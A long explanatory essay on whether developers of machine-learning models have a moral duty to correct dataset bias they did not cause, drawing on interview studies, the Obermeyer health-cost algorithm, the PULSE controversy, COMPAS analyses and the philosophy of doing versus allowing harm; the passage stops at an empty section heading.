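# Do researchers who build a model have a moral duty to correct dataset bias they did not cause?

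## The question and the terms it needs

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Its builders collect a dataset, such as past X-rays with their diagnoses or past loans with their repayment records, and a training procedure fits the model to the patterns in it. Many datasets hold few examples from some groups or preserve the effects of past discrimination. Dataset bias is a systematic feature of training data that leads a model to serve or describe some groups worse than others. Demographic skew is the kind of dataset bias in which the data represent groups unequally. The developers of a model (anyone who designs or trains one, in a university or a company) usually did not cause the bias in its data. Do they have a moral duty to correct it?

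*Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence* (Aquino, Carter and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 72 people who work in or around healthcare AI. Some developers and entrepreneurs accepted that bias exists, described it as unintentional, and concluded that they had no obligation to correct it.

### What practitioners think they owe

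Yves Saint James Aquino, a clinician and bioethicist, conducted the interviews by Zoom or telephone, and each lasted 20 to 90 minutes. The participants were 22 clinicians, 17 regulatory experts, 10 developers, 8 researchers, 7 entrepreneurs, 5 healthcare administrators and 3 patient and consumer representatives. The team recruited them through Twitter, mailing lists and direct invitations, and later sought people who could fill gaps in the analysis. The interviews covered the ethics, law and social effects of healthcare AI, and bias was one of several topics.

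Most participants, chiefly clinicians and regulatory experts, took what the authors call a "bias-critical" view, that biased systems can endanger patients and deepen health inequalities. A small group from all roles took a "bias-apologist" view. They granted that bias exists but did not think it raised more of an ethical problem than ordinary medicine does. "Don't get me started on doctor bias," said one entrepreneur, and a screening manager pointed out that people can at least measure an algorithm's biases. Another small group, which included developers, entrepreneurs and screening managers but no regulatory experts, denied that there was a problem. They thought that bias occurred in other industries or other countries, or that it could not arise in medical imaging because "a rib fracture is a rib fracture" whoever the patient is.

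The apologists argued that because they did not create the bias, they need not redress it. Aquino and colleagues summarize this argument but don't quote any informant making it. The nearest quotation comes from a developer and researcher in bioinformatics, who said, "We're definitely using biased data sets." The speaker's excuse was that the team used the data it could get. That is a slightly different argument, because it would apply equally to someone who had collected the data personally.

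People who wanted something done also disagreed about who should do it. Some, mainly developers and data scientists, assigned the job to experts outside science and technology. One developer agreed that a dataset needs enough samples from every group but thought someone else should get them. Others, from various roles, held that all the professions involved, including developers, share the task. Both sides included critics and apologists. The authors suggest that people who want to hand the job to others may think that technical people are not at fault for unjust social structures and so need not respond to them, or that they lack the training to do so. Only the first reason concerns who caused the injustice. Lack of training is a practical obstacle that a developer can often overcome by working with people who are trained.

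The interviews show that these positions exist but not how common they are, because the team chose participants for variety, did not report how many held each of the three views and did not put every question to everyone. Only 17 of the 72 participants were mainly developers or entrepreneurs. The authors acknowledge that the breadth of the interviews sometimes limited their depth. Participants also understood "bias" in different ways, so some who denied it may have had something else in mind. The authors also take a side. Relying on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of responsibility without fault, they argue that developers should act even where they are not to blame.

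Later studies found related attitudes in other fields. Smith (2025), in *The Gendered Algorithm*, interviewed 25 leaders, investors and data scientists connected with companies that use smartphone data to score borrowers in low- and middle-income countries. Interviewees reported that fewer women than men get loans and that women's loans are smaller. They could give reasons for the gap, such as men's greater access to smartphones, but treated it as outside their responsibility. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, spoke to 26 practitioners with projects across 23 countries. When fairness competed with performance or deadlines, most left it out of the decision.

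Developers can also shift responsibility to users. Hopkins and Booth (2021), in *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, interviewed 17 people at start-ups, smaller companies and public bodies, and several thought it safe to release a possibly biased model because a human could overrule it. Hopkins and Booth found this troubling because earlier research had shown that people tend to defer to a model's prediction even when they would do better on their own. If the makers of the data are responsible for everything before the developers' work and users for everything after it, the developers have little responsibility left.

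*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 35 interviews about US lending with engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Every interviewee at an institution under fair lending law described a unit that monitors compliance. The institutions' motives were mostly legal. One vendor said, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." Practice is less consistent where no such law applies. The nine practitioners in *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) described their organisations' fairness rules as fragmented and unevenly applied.

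A legal duty does not settle the moral question, though. After Black and colleagues had collected their data, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule that removed disparate impact (an unjustified disparity between groups, whatever the lender intended) from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Whether or not the Act itself still forbids such disparities, the rule did not change the moral complaint of an applicant whom a biased model had turned down.

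### How injustice gets into a dataset

A typical dataset is a large table in which each row is a case, such as a patient or a borrower. Most columns hold facts about the case, and one holds the outcome the developer wants to predict, called the label. The model begins as a formula with many adjustable numbers. During training, a procedure runs the formula on the rows, compares its predictions with the recorded labels and adjusts the numbers to reduce the average error. The trained model is the formula with its final numbers. It can make predictions about people who were not in the table, but everything it has learned about the world comes from the table.

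A model can have high overall accuracy and still often be wrong for a smaller group. Suppose developers test a model on 1,000 patients, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and it is right for 95 per cent of group A and 65 per cent of group B. That makes 855 + 65 = 920 correct answers, or 92 per cent. One practitioner whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". The model in this example would pass that test even though it is wrong for 35 per cent of group B.

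Demographic skew can produce this pattern even if every row is correct. Aquino and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that developers trained mainly on images of light-skinned patients. It had about half the diagnostic accuracy on lesions in African-American patients. The interviewees who thought imaging was immune to bias were considering images one at a time, which cannot reveal skew across the collection.

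When the trouble lies in the records themselves, injustice can have entered in two ways, and they call for different responses.

Unequal care can make medical records false. Aquino and colleagues note that members of racial minorities in the United States disproportionately get care at hospitals with poorer imaging equipment and fewer specialists to read the scans, and have a higher risk of diagnostic error. If a rushed generalist misses a tumour, the scan may be recorded as healthy, and a model trained on that record learns the mistake as fact.

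A dataset can also be biased when its records are accurate, because the conditions they describe are unfair. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm, widely used in US healthcare, for identifying patients who need extra care. Its developers used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Because American healthcare spends less on Black patients, the algorithm rated them as less needy and under-enrolled them, even when they were sicker than white patients. The data contained no information about race. The cost figures could all have been correct, in which case an auditor checking them against the hospital's accounts would have found no errors.

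Developers who trust in accuracy tend to miss bias in accurate data. "Data will never lie," the co-founder of an Indian lending company told Smith. But a dataset may correctly record that a woman earns less than her brother and has no formal job, and a lender who asks only whether the entry is correct will see no bias in it. Her low income may still be the result of discrimination. If so, refusing her a loan because of a low credit score compounds the injustice, which the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's principle opposes. Smith's interviewees across the companies agreed that women repay more reliably than men, so women's smaller loans do not simply reflect a worse repayment record. However, nobody clarified whether women were asking to borrow less or the companies were offering them less.

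What "correcting" can mean depends on this difference. Correcting a false record means replacing it with the right value, which exists at least in principle. If the record accurately describes an unfair condition, there is no better value to substitute. The developer has to do something else, such as predict illness instead of cost or weight the cases differently, and defend that choice on moral as well as factual grounds.

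### Duty, reasons and responsibility

A duty is something it is wrong not to do, unless another reason outweighs it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend has a duty to turn up, but does nothing wrong by missing the meeting to help at a car crash.

Philosophers call a consideration a pro tanto reason if it always counts for or against an act but other reasons can outweigh it. Better data would spare some patients a wrong diagnosis, which is a pro tanto reason to improve the data. The work would also delay a tool that would benefit many others, which is a pro tanto reason against doing it. A person can have a reason to do something without having a duty to do it. For example, the pleasure a gift would bring is a reason to give it, but most people do nothing wrong by keeping their money.

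An act is supererogatory if it is good to do but not required. Giving a kidney to a stranger is the usual example. Anyone who calls correcting dataset bias a voluntary good considers it supererogatory, and so praises researchers for doing it but doesn't criticise them for leaving it undone.

The remarks that Boufaied and colleagues collected fit these headings well. One practitioner said that if fairness could not be guaranteed, "I extend deadlines", which is how a person treats a duty. Another would meet the deadline but tell the supervisor or customer that fairness issues remained. That looks like a pro tanto reason outweighed by a stronger one, leaving a smaller duty to disclose the problem. For a third, fairness was "a cherry on top of the cake". These classifications are tentative because the practitioners were describing their priorities under pressure, not stating a moral theory, and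 many people neglect things they believe to be duties.

"Responsibility" causes more confusion than the other terms because it has three meanings. A storm can be responsible for a blocked road in the sense that it caused the blockage. A driver who parked across both lanes is responsible in the sense of being to blame. To blame someone is to hold a wrong against them, which is normally unfair if they could not have known better and could not have acted otherwise. The council's road crew is responsible for clearing the road, whether a storm or a driver blocked it, because that is its job. So developers who say "we are not responsible for the bias" can be right that they did not cause it and are not to blame for it, but still be mistaken about whether it is their job to deal with it.

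The developers and entrepreneurs in Aquino's study relied on the word "unintentional", which concerns blame. A motorist who accidentally knocks over a cyclist has still caused the injury. The lack of intention may excuse the motorist from some or all of the blame, but it does not show that someone else caused the injury or that the motorist may drive on.

### The argument from non-causation

Put as strongly as it allows, the developers' reasoning runs as follows:

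1. Only those who cause a harm have a duty to correct it.
2. Developers did not cause the bias in the data.
3. So for developers, correction is at most a voluntary good.

This is the argument from non-causation, and it is appealing. People generally expect whoever broke a thing to fix it, and it seems unfair to make someone who arrived later do it instead. Thousands of developers may also use the same public dataset, and any one of them can ask why they in particular should correct it. The conclusion is also moderate, since it still allows us to admire a developer who corrects the bias.

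Premise 1 depends on the word "only". Few people would deny that those who cause a harm ought to correct it, but the premise adds that nobody else ever has to, and a single clear exception is enough to refute that. A hospital doctor, for example, must treat a patient's pneumonia despite not having caused it. Defenders of the argument will reply that the doctor took on that duty with the job, and may amend the premise to allow for duties that people have accepted. The amendment is reasonable, but they must then show that someone who chooses to build a diagnostic model has not accepted a similar duty.

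The problem with premise 2 is harder to see. Premise 1 is about a harm, but premise 2 is about the bias in the data. That bias can lead to a wrong diagnosis for a dark-skinned patient only after somebody chooses the photographs, trains a classifier on them, decides which tests it must pass, and offers it to clinics that treat such patients. A clinic must then use it. The developer did not cause the photographs to show mostly light skin, but took part in several of the later steps.

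The argument therefore has to use "harm" in one sense. If the harm is the state of the data, premise 2 is usually true, but the argument shows at most that developers have no duty to repair the dataset, and leaves open what they owe the people the model will be used on. If the harm is what the model does to those people, the argument addresses the right question, but premise 2 becomes "developers did not cause the harm that the model does", which may well be false.

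We can say only that this may well be false, because developers differ in how much they control. In *Can AI developers avoid bias in public health applications?*, Harms, Ankeny and colleagues (2026) list the limits on developers who work in health. Dataset managers decide what data to include and release. Privacy rules may require developers to work through systems that keep them from seeing the data directly. Some developers adapt a model whose owner discloses little about how it was made, and some have left the project by the time a clinic uses the result. The authors ask whether developers should be responsible for poor performance on a group about which no data exist, but they do not answer the question.

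The distinction between data and harm helps with part of their question. Developers rarely cause the lack of data on that group, but the decision to offer the model for use on the group anyway is sometimes theirs. One clinician in Aquino's study wanted published trials to state whom an algorithm works for, such as white men over 70, instead of claiming generally that it reads chest X-rays well. A developer who did that might prevent much of the harm, even though the dataset would remain just as skewed.

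American lenders already work under a similar rule. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that the consumer bureau had been clear about the lender's responsibility "to make sure that their models are not causing disparate impact". As the lawyer described it, the obligation concerned the model's effect on applicants, and a lender could not meet it by showing that someone else had compiled the credit histories.

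## What model builders add to skewed data

Premise 2, that developers did not cause the bias in the data, can be true even if the harm a model does depends heavily on what they did after getting the data. Developers make several choices, any of which can change who gets hurt. They choose what the model predicts (the target), what counts as a good set of predictions (the objective) and which facts about a person the model may use (the features). They often set the score at which a prediction becomes a decision (the cutoff). They also pick the cases for testing the model (the evaluation set) and have a say in whether to release it.

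### The screening example

Suppose a clinic wants a model that scores each patient's scan, and will send everyone who scores above a cutoff for further tests. The developers have records of 1,000 people, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and every record is correct. Healthy people in group B tend to score higher than healthy people in group A, for reasons unrelated to the disease. With a low cutoff, the model makes few mistakes in group A, but the clinic sends many healthy people in group B for tests they don't need. With a high cutoff, the model works well for group B but misses some people in group A who are ill.

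| Choice | Errors in A (900 people) | Errors in B (100 people) | Total errors | Average of the two error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cutoff | 45 (5%) | 30 (30%) | 75 | 17.5% |
| High cutoff | 135 (15%) | 5 (5%) | 140 | 10% |
| Low for A, high for B | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 | 5% |

A developer who wants the fewest total errors will pick the low cutoff, which makes 75 errors, compared with 140 for the high cutoff. One who gives the two groups equal weight will compare the averages in the last column and pick the high cutoff. Using a separate cutoff for each group works better than either, but the clinic would have to know which group each patient belongs to. It may not have that information, and the law may limit its use.

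The records are the same in every row, so the choice of objective determines who gets wrong results. With the low cutoff, a person in group B is six times as likely to get a wrong result as a person in group A. The developers could have avoided that disparity without collecting any new records.

The high cutoff is not necessarily the right one, because it spares 25 people in group B but causes 90 more errors in group A, and in this example the 90 are mostly missed illnesses while the 25 are mostly needless tests. Counting a missed illness and a needless test as one error each is a further choice, and reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. The example does show that minimizing errors is a decision with consequences for particular people, even if it is the software's default. In *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022), the philosopher Catherine Stinson argues that developers often treat maximum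 average accuracy as the obvious goal, but that they choose it, and that it favours whatever works for the majority.

The choice of cutoff also depends on the data. If the records had covered 500 people from each group, the low cutoff would have produced 175 errors and the high one 100, so a developer who only minimised total errors would have picked the high one. The low cutoff produces fewer total errors only when group B makes up less than about 29 per cent of the records. Group B's 30 per cent error rate therefore results from both the skew and the objective, and changing either would reduce it to 5 per cent.

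### Cost as a stand-in for need

In the screening example, the developers predict the right thing and only have to decide where to set the cutoff. The makers of the care-management algorithm made their most important choice earlier, when they used health costs as a stand-in for health needs.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared a health care algorithm's risk scores with patients' actual health. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the researchers had the records of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. They found more signs of uncontrolled illness in Black patients than in white patients with the same score, and calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

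An ordinary accuracy check would have missed this because the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) points out in revisiting the case. The problem was that the algorithm's makers chose costs as the thing to predict. The same paper labels a set of patient records separately by total costs, avoidable costs and number of active chronic conditions, so records of this kind can support more than one target.

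The manufacturer's response is useful evidence of how much it could control. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, Obermeyer's team took the findings to the company, which confirmed them on data from more than 3.5 million patients. The company and the researchers then built a version that predicted a mix of costs and chronic conditions. This version reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure.

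The company did not cause American healthcare to spend less on Black patients, and it could not have stopped that. But it chose to predict spending, and a different target removed most of the bias while the unequal spending continued. If premise 2 is about the harm the model did, it is false here. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm as typical of the industry, which may reduce the blame the company deserves but doesn't change why sick patients got low scores.

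### PULSE and the quarrel of 2020

The best-known public argument about whether bias comes from data or from developers concerned PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred pictures of faces (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020). Many different sharp faces shrink to the same blurred image, so no method can recover the original from the blur alone. Earlier developers usually trained their systems to minimise the average squared difference, pixel by pixel, between the output and the true picture. The output that minimises this error is a weighted average of all the faces that fit, which looks smeared. PULSE instead uses a generator, a model that turns lists of random numbers into realistic faces, and searches for a list that produces a face matching the blurred input when shrunk. The input's few coarse pixels leave most features undetermined, so the generator fills them in.

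The Duke University team used an existing generator, StyleGAN, which researchers at the chip company Nvidia had trained on photographs from Flickr. In June 2020 somebody posted an online demo of PULSE, and within about a day another user entered a blurred picture of Barack Obama and got back a picture of a white man.

*Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), Andrey Kurenkov's review in The Gradient of what followed, reproduces many of the messages. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine learning (ML) "systems are biased when data is biased." He explained that PULSE had been trained mainly on photographs of white people, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, replied, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." The exchange ran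 for about a week and became in part an argument about how LeCun had spoken to Gebru, a Black woman and an expert on the subject. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* reports that it ended with LeCun leaving the site.

LeCun and Gebru were closer on the technical question than their quarrel suggests. LeCun clarified that the first message was about PULSE in particular, and listed five causes of social bias in machine learning: the data, the features, the structure of the model, the objective and how people deploy it. Gebru's objection also went beyond technical causes. In a conference tutorial that month, which VentureBeat quotes, Gebru had said that fairness "is about society as well" as datasets and mathematics.

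LeCun was probably right about the immediate cause. In its updated paper, the Duke team reported that StyleGAN produces white faces much more often than others, and cited a study in which 72.6 per cent of artificially generated faces looked white and 10.1 per cent Black. But LeCun's remark about Senegal also implies that choosing a different collection of photographs would have changed the result. The Duke team had not taken the photographs or built the generator, but it had chosen to use that generator and to apply the method to faces. Menon and colleagues describe the method as generally applicable and mention medicine and astronomy, and the critic Fabian Offert argued that they could have demonstrated it on something else. Menon and colleagues also point out that the method can produce many different faces from one blurred image, any of which might be the original. Showing several of them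 would have warned users how uncertain each one was.

LeCun's proposed remedy supports Gebru's side more than LeCun seems to have noticed. LeCun wrote that the most efficient solution was to equalise how often each category of example appears during training. The researcher Alex Rubinsteyn answered that this is also an algorithmic choice. The second developer in the screening example does something similar by counting the groups equally without adding any records. So even if the problem is biased data, the developer may still be able to fix it.

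Some of the replies to LeCun were weaker. El Mahdi El Mhamdi claimed that a model trained on the entire American population would make almost everyone look white if it minimised squared error, while more people might look Black if it minimised absolute error. The objective does matter even when the data are representative, but the example is doubtful, because minimising absolute error leads to the median, which tends to follow the majority more closely than the average does. PULSE also does not average faces.

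### Researchers and product engineers

LeCun also held that the people who needed to take more care were "not so much ML researchers but ML engineers". In a message that The Gradient reproduces, he explained that bias does far more damage in a product people use than in published research.

A biased product can deprive somebody of a job or a diagnosis, and a biased figure in a paper usually can't. This is a reason for engineers to take more care than researchers, but not for researchers to take none. Others accused LeCun of believing that researchers need take no care, but he told The Verge that this was a misreading and denied ever suggesting that research has no part in setting norms.

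Dividing the labour this way is a problem because engineers build on what researchers release. Alex Polozov, one of the researchers who replied, pointed out that researchers often publish models without considering bias and leave others to embed them as they see fit. PULSE had already passed from Nvidia to Duke to the stranger who made the demo before Obama's picture was run through it. LeCun had said in the same discussion that anyone who builds on another team's trained model inherits its biases. An engineer at the end of such a chain may not know what the earlier choices were, let alone be able to undo them.

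Researchers' choice of evaluation set has a similar effect. A method that scores well on the field's standard test gets published and copied. If that test contains mostly white faces, researchers will favour methods that work on white faces, without anyone intending it. David Ha of Google made roughly this objection and added that telling engineers to "simply" retrain on unbiased data doesn't help.

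The researchers' best defenders pointed out that researchers have to use the standard datasets, flaws included, to compare their results with earlier ones. On this view, a researcher who states the bias clearly has done enough. This is reasonable for much academic work, though it still implies a duty to find out about the bias and report it. One participant in an online discussion listed other steps that require no new data, such as giving more weight to under-represented examples and reporting how the results change.

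After the complaints, the Duke team added a section on bias and a model card, a short standard document that sets out how a model performs for different groups. *Large Scale Qualitative Evaluation of Generative Image Model Outputs* (2023) argues that exploring a model's outputs on a large scale could help researchers find its weaknesses before release, and uses PULSE as an example. The study ran PULSE on 30,000 celebrity portraits shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and compared the results with the originals. PULSE produced a face for 22,092 portraits and failed on the other 7,908. The portraits came from an existing collection, so lack of data was no obstacle to such a check.

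### Dividing the bias into percentages

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) concludes that 79.42 per cent of the bias in the output of COMPAS comes from the dataset and 20.58 per cent from the model. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again.

Researchers worked with 60,789 records that the news organisation ProPublica had made public, each with a COMPAS score from 1 to 10. Because the COMPAS formula is a trade secret, they trained a stand-in by logistic regression, a standard method that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of facts about a person. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the dataset, and 2.66 times as likely in the stand-in's predictions.

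A model can widen a gap that already exists in its data. Suppose 60 of every 100 people with a certain profile have high scores. A model given only the profile must label all 100 the same way, and it makes the fewest errors by labelling them all high risk. If the profile is more common among Black defendants, the gap between the groups grows. Khern-am-nuai and a colleague had earlier found the same effect in records of American mortgage applications, where a standard model increased the racial disparity by more than 13 per cent.

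The finding that the model widened the gap is more secure than the percentages. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai express each gap as a ratio, with 1 meaning equality, and get 0.4821 for the dataset and 0.3755 for the predictions. The distance from equality therefore grows from 0.5179 to 0.6245, or by 0.1066. That increase is 20.58 per cent of the dataset's gap but about 17 per cent of the gap in the predictions, which leaves 83 per cent for the dataset. If we instead measure the gap by how many times likelier Black people are to be high risk, the excess over equality grows from 1.07 to 1.66, and the dataset's share is only about 65 per cent. The article also gives two cutoffs for "high risk", a score of 6 in the main text and 5 in an appendix, and moving the cutoff could change all these figures.

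A more basic problem is what counts as data. The labels in this dataset are scores that COMPAS produced, so the share of bias attributed to the dataset includes the work of earlier developers. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves trace much of the bias to the human decision to use rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. American police arrest Black people more often than their offending would explain, so a tool that predicts arrests well will overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

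Developers may have to use arrests as a substitute for crimes to some extent, since nobody has full records of who commits crimes. Even then, they can choose the model's features with the gap between the two in mind. In an example that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes per arrest. Adding the neighbourhood to the model makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime, so in this case the developers should leave it out.

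Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021), in *Who's responsible?*, divided the disparity almost the opposite way for a different model, which classified faces as male or female. They trained it on 1,000 images, of which 21 per cent showed women and 5 per cent Black people, and tested it on 800 images from a balanced collection. The model was 22.9 percentage points more accurate for white men than for Black women. They attributed 22.1 of those points to the algorithm and less than one to the training images.

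Their method adapts the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's result among its members by averaging what each adds to every possible smaller team. The algorithm's share is the average difference between its performance and a baseline's, over random subsets of every size drawn from the training images. The baseline was an imaginary classifier that performs equally well, or equally badly, for every group, so the algorithm's share is its average accuracy gap between groups across the subsets. But a random subset of a skewed collection is usually about as skewed as the whole, so the result doesn't show that the gap would have survived training on balanced images. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that a measure combining equality with overall accuracy might give the algorithm a smaller share. They had also passed every image through a network that other researchers had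 trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and they didn't count those photographs as data. In the COMPAS analysis, by contrast, they counted an earlier model's output as data.

The screening example shows why no such division is uniquely correct. Balancing the records would cut group B's error rate from 30 to 5 per cent, and so would weighting the groups equally. Because either change alone removes all 25 percentage points, each factor could be credited with 100 per cent of the reduction, for a total of 200 per cent. The Shapley formula would give each factor half, which is a sensible convention but not one that further study of the clinic could show to be true.

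Even a percentage that everyone accepted would be little help in judging moral responsibility. Suppose a supplier delivers spoiled fish and a cook serves it. If the cook could smell that the fish was off, the diners have a serious complaint against the cook, even though all the bacteria came from the supplier. If the fish smelled fresh and the supplier had always been reliable, the complaint is much weaker. The percentages are the same in both cases, but what the cook knew and could have done is different, and that can't be calculated from error rates.

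A share above zero, on any reasonable scale, still refutes a developer's claim that the model only reflects the data. The COMPAS result does so for one common type of model. It also challenges the argument from non-causation on its own terms, because whoever caused the extra disparity would have a duty to correct at least that part. The figures can help developers choose a remedy too. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that drawing a better sample of arrests would not help with COMPAS, because the arrests themselves are skewed.

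### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

Stinson distinguishes between where in a system a bias lies and who, if anyone, bears moral or legal responsibility for it. A bias can lie in the choice of problem, the data, the design of the algorithm, the finished model or its use. Locating it doesn't settle who is responsible.

A case from the Toronto area shows that accurate data can still lead to a biased outcome. In 2020, school boards there assigned online students to virtual classes in alphabetical order, then took longer than planned to hire enough teachers. Classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The list of names was complete and correct. The bias came from combining a harmless-looking rule with a teacher shortage. Stinson thinks it may be a grey area whether the officials should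 have foreseen this.

Stinson judges such cases using a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas. People are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have noticed. Either fault is possible whether the bias is in the data or the model. A company that knows its photographs show mostly white faces, and still sells a face-recognition product worldwide, is reckless even though the bias is in the data. A team may be neither reckless nor negligent if its model widens a gap in a way that no one had yet documented.

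Sometimes nobody can say where the bias is. Street Bump was a phone app that detected bumps during car journeys and reported them to help a city direct its road repairs. Wealthier neighbourhoods had more smartphones, so they sent more reports. The fault could be in the data, in the decision to rely on phones, or in a mismatch between the users the designers expected and the ones they got. Whichever it is, we can still ask whether the designers should have considered who owns a smartphone.

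Premise 2 is about where the bias came from. To reach a conclusion about duty, a defender also needs something like the principle that people are responsible only for faults in the parts they made themselves. Under that principle, the maker of the PULSE demo could blame Duke, Duke could blame Nvidia's generator, and Nvidia could blame the people who had uploaded the photographs. Each might be right about the source of the bias, but nobody would be responsible for the result.

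A more careful defender might concede that developers contribute something. The defender could still argue that a developer who accepts the usual target and the default objective only lets an existing disadvantage continue, which is less serious than creating one.

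## Doing harm and allowing harm

A developer who claims only to be letting an existing disadvantage continue relies on a distinction that many moral philosophers accept, between doing harm, which means bringing it about, and allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, pointed out that most of us allow people in distant countries to starve. She thought there was "surely something wrong with us" for this, but that morality as well as the law distinguishes it from sending them poisoned food.

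### Why harming may be worse than not helping

Foot called the duty not to injure people a negative duty and the duty to help them a positive one, and argued that negative duties are generally stricter. Suppose a hospital has one large dose of a scarce drug, which could save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. Foot thought the doctors should save the five, but that they may not kill someone and make a serum from the body, even if that would also save five. Both choices trade one life for five, but with the drug the doctors are choosing whom to help, while to make the serum they would have to injure one person in order to help others.

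Another explanation is that the killers intend a death, while the doctors who withhold the drug don't. Foot tested this with a hospital that can save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The death would be an unintended side effect, but making the gas still seems wrong. So people can break the duty not to injure without intending an injury.

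Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, based the distinction on rights. Quinn argued that if others could rightly injure a person whenever they stood to gain more than the person would lose, that person's body would in effect belong to the community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument doesn't show what is special about rights against harm, because we could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

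In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard describes two versions of a case in which Bob has a snakebite and will die unless he gets to hospital quickly. In the first, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor. In the second, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think Bob may drive on in the second version but may not push the boulder in the first, although in both versions Bob can save his own life only if Victor dies.

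Woollard's explanation is that owning something, including one's own body, requires two protections. A laptop isn't really mine if anyone may use it, or if I must type strangers' documents on it whenever that would help them more than it would burden me. A rule against doing harm gives the first protection, and permission to allow some harm gives the second. To distinguish doing harm from allowing it, Woollard asks whether an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts links a person's behaviour to the harm. If Bob pushes a boulder and it rolls into Victor, the push and the roll form such a chain. The fact that Bob's car was not in the boulder's path is normally just a background condition, not part of the chain.

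### Objections to the distinction

Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, compared two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in planning to do the same, sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water, and watches him drown. Jones could not defend himself by saying "I only let him die." Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He thought it usually seems worse because most killings we hear about are murders, while most cases we hear about of letting someone die involve doctors acting from humane motives.

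Quinn replied that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified act is. Police need less justification than a neighbour to enter a house without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Smith and Jones have no justification, so their equal guilt doesn't refute Quinn. Shelly Kagan opposed the distinction but also rejected Rachels's inference, because a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may matter in another.

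In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) argues that a constraint against doing harm cannot be coherently defended. On one test he rejects, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed. A new king refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the test implies that the king killed him, when he only let him die. If the test is instead whether the harm would have happened had the agent reacted differently, everyone who fails to save a drowning swimmer has done harm, and the distinction between doing and allowing harm disappears. Woollard's test avoids these results, but it depends on who owns what, which is often unclear for data and medical care.

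A blog post, *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, objects that the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not matter to potential victims in the right way. A patient with a missed tumour may well care more about the tumour than about whether a developer did the harm or allowed it. Woollard could answer that patients also care about having a say over their own bodies. That answer is stronger for a patient facing an injection than for one whose scan nobody read properly.

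### Enabling harm and other people's choices

Some acts don't fit clearly into either category. Foot described a kind of allowing that is close to enabling, in which someone removes an obstacle, such as by pulling out a plug and letting the water run away. Suppose a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net. If his enemy pulls the net away, most people would say that the enemy killed him. If the firefighter moves the net to catch five others, this seems closer to letting him die. The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains the difference partly by who provided the protection and whether it was already working without further effort.

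Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as distinct from both doing and allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think people should bear greater burdens to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and greater burdens to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it.

Lawyers have traditionally held that a free and informed act by someone else can break the chain of causation between an act and a harm. Foot held that refraining from injury is "a stricter duty than to prevent other people from inflicting injury", though she thought the second duty was very strict too. But an intervening choice doesn't always reduce the responsibility of the person who acted first. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. Their customers chose to cook with it without knowing this, and Foot says the merchants would still count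 as murderers in both law and morality. If a restaurant owner had read a clear warning and served the oil anyway, much more of the responsibility would have passed to the owner.

The excuse that somebody else would have done the same is weaker. In an example of Howard-Snyder's, an assassin shoots a man whom a second assassin would otherwise have shot. The first assassin has plainly killed him. Developers may be right that the clinic would otherwise have bought an equally biased model from a competitor, but it doesn't follow that they only allowed the harm their own model caused.

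### Three people and one skewed dataset

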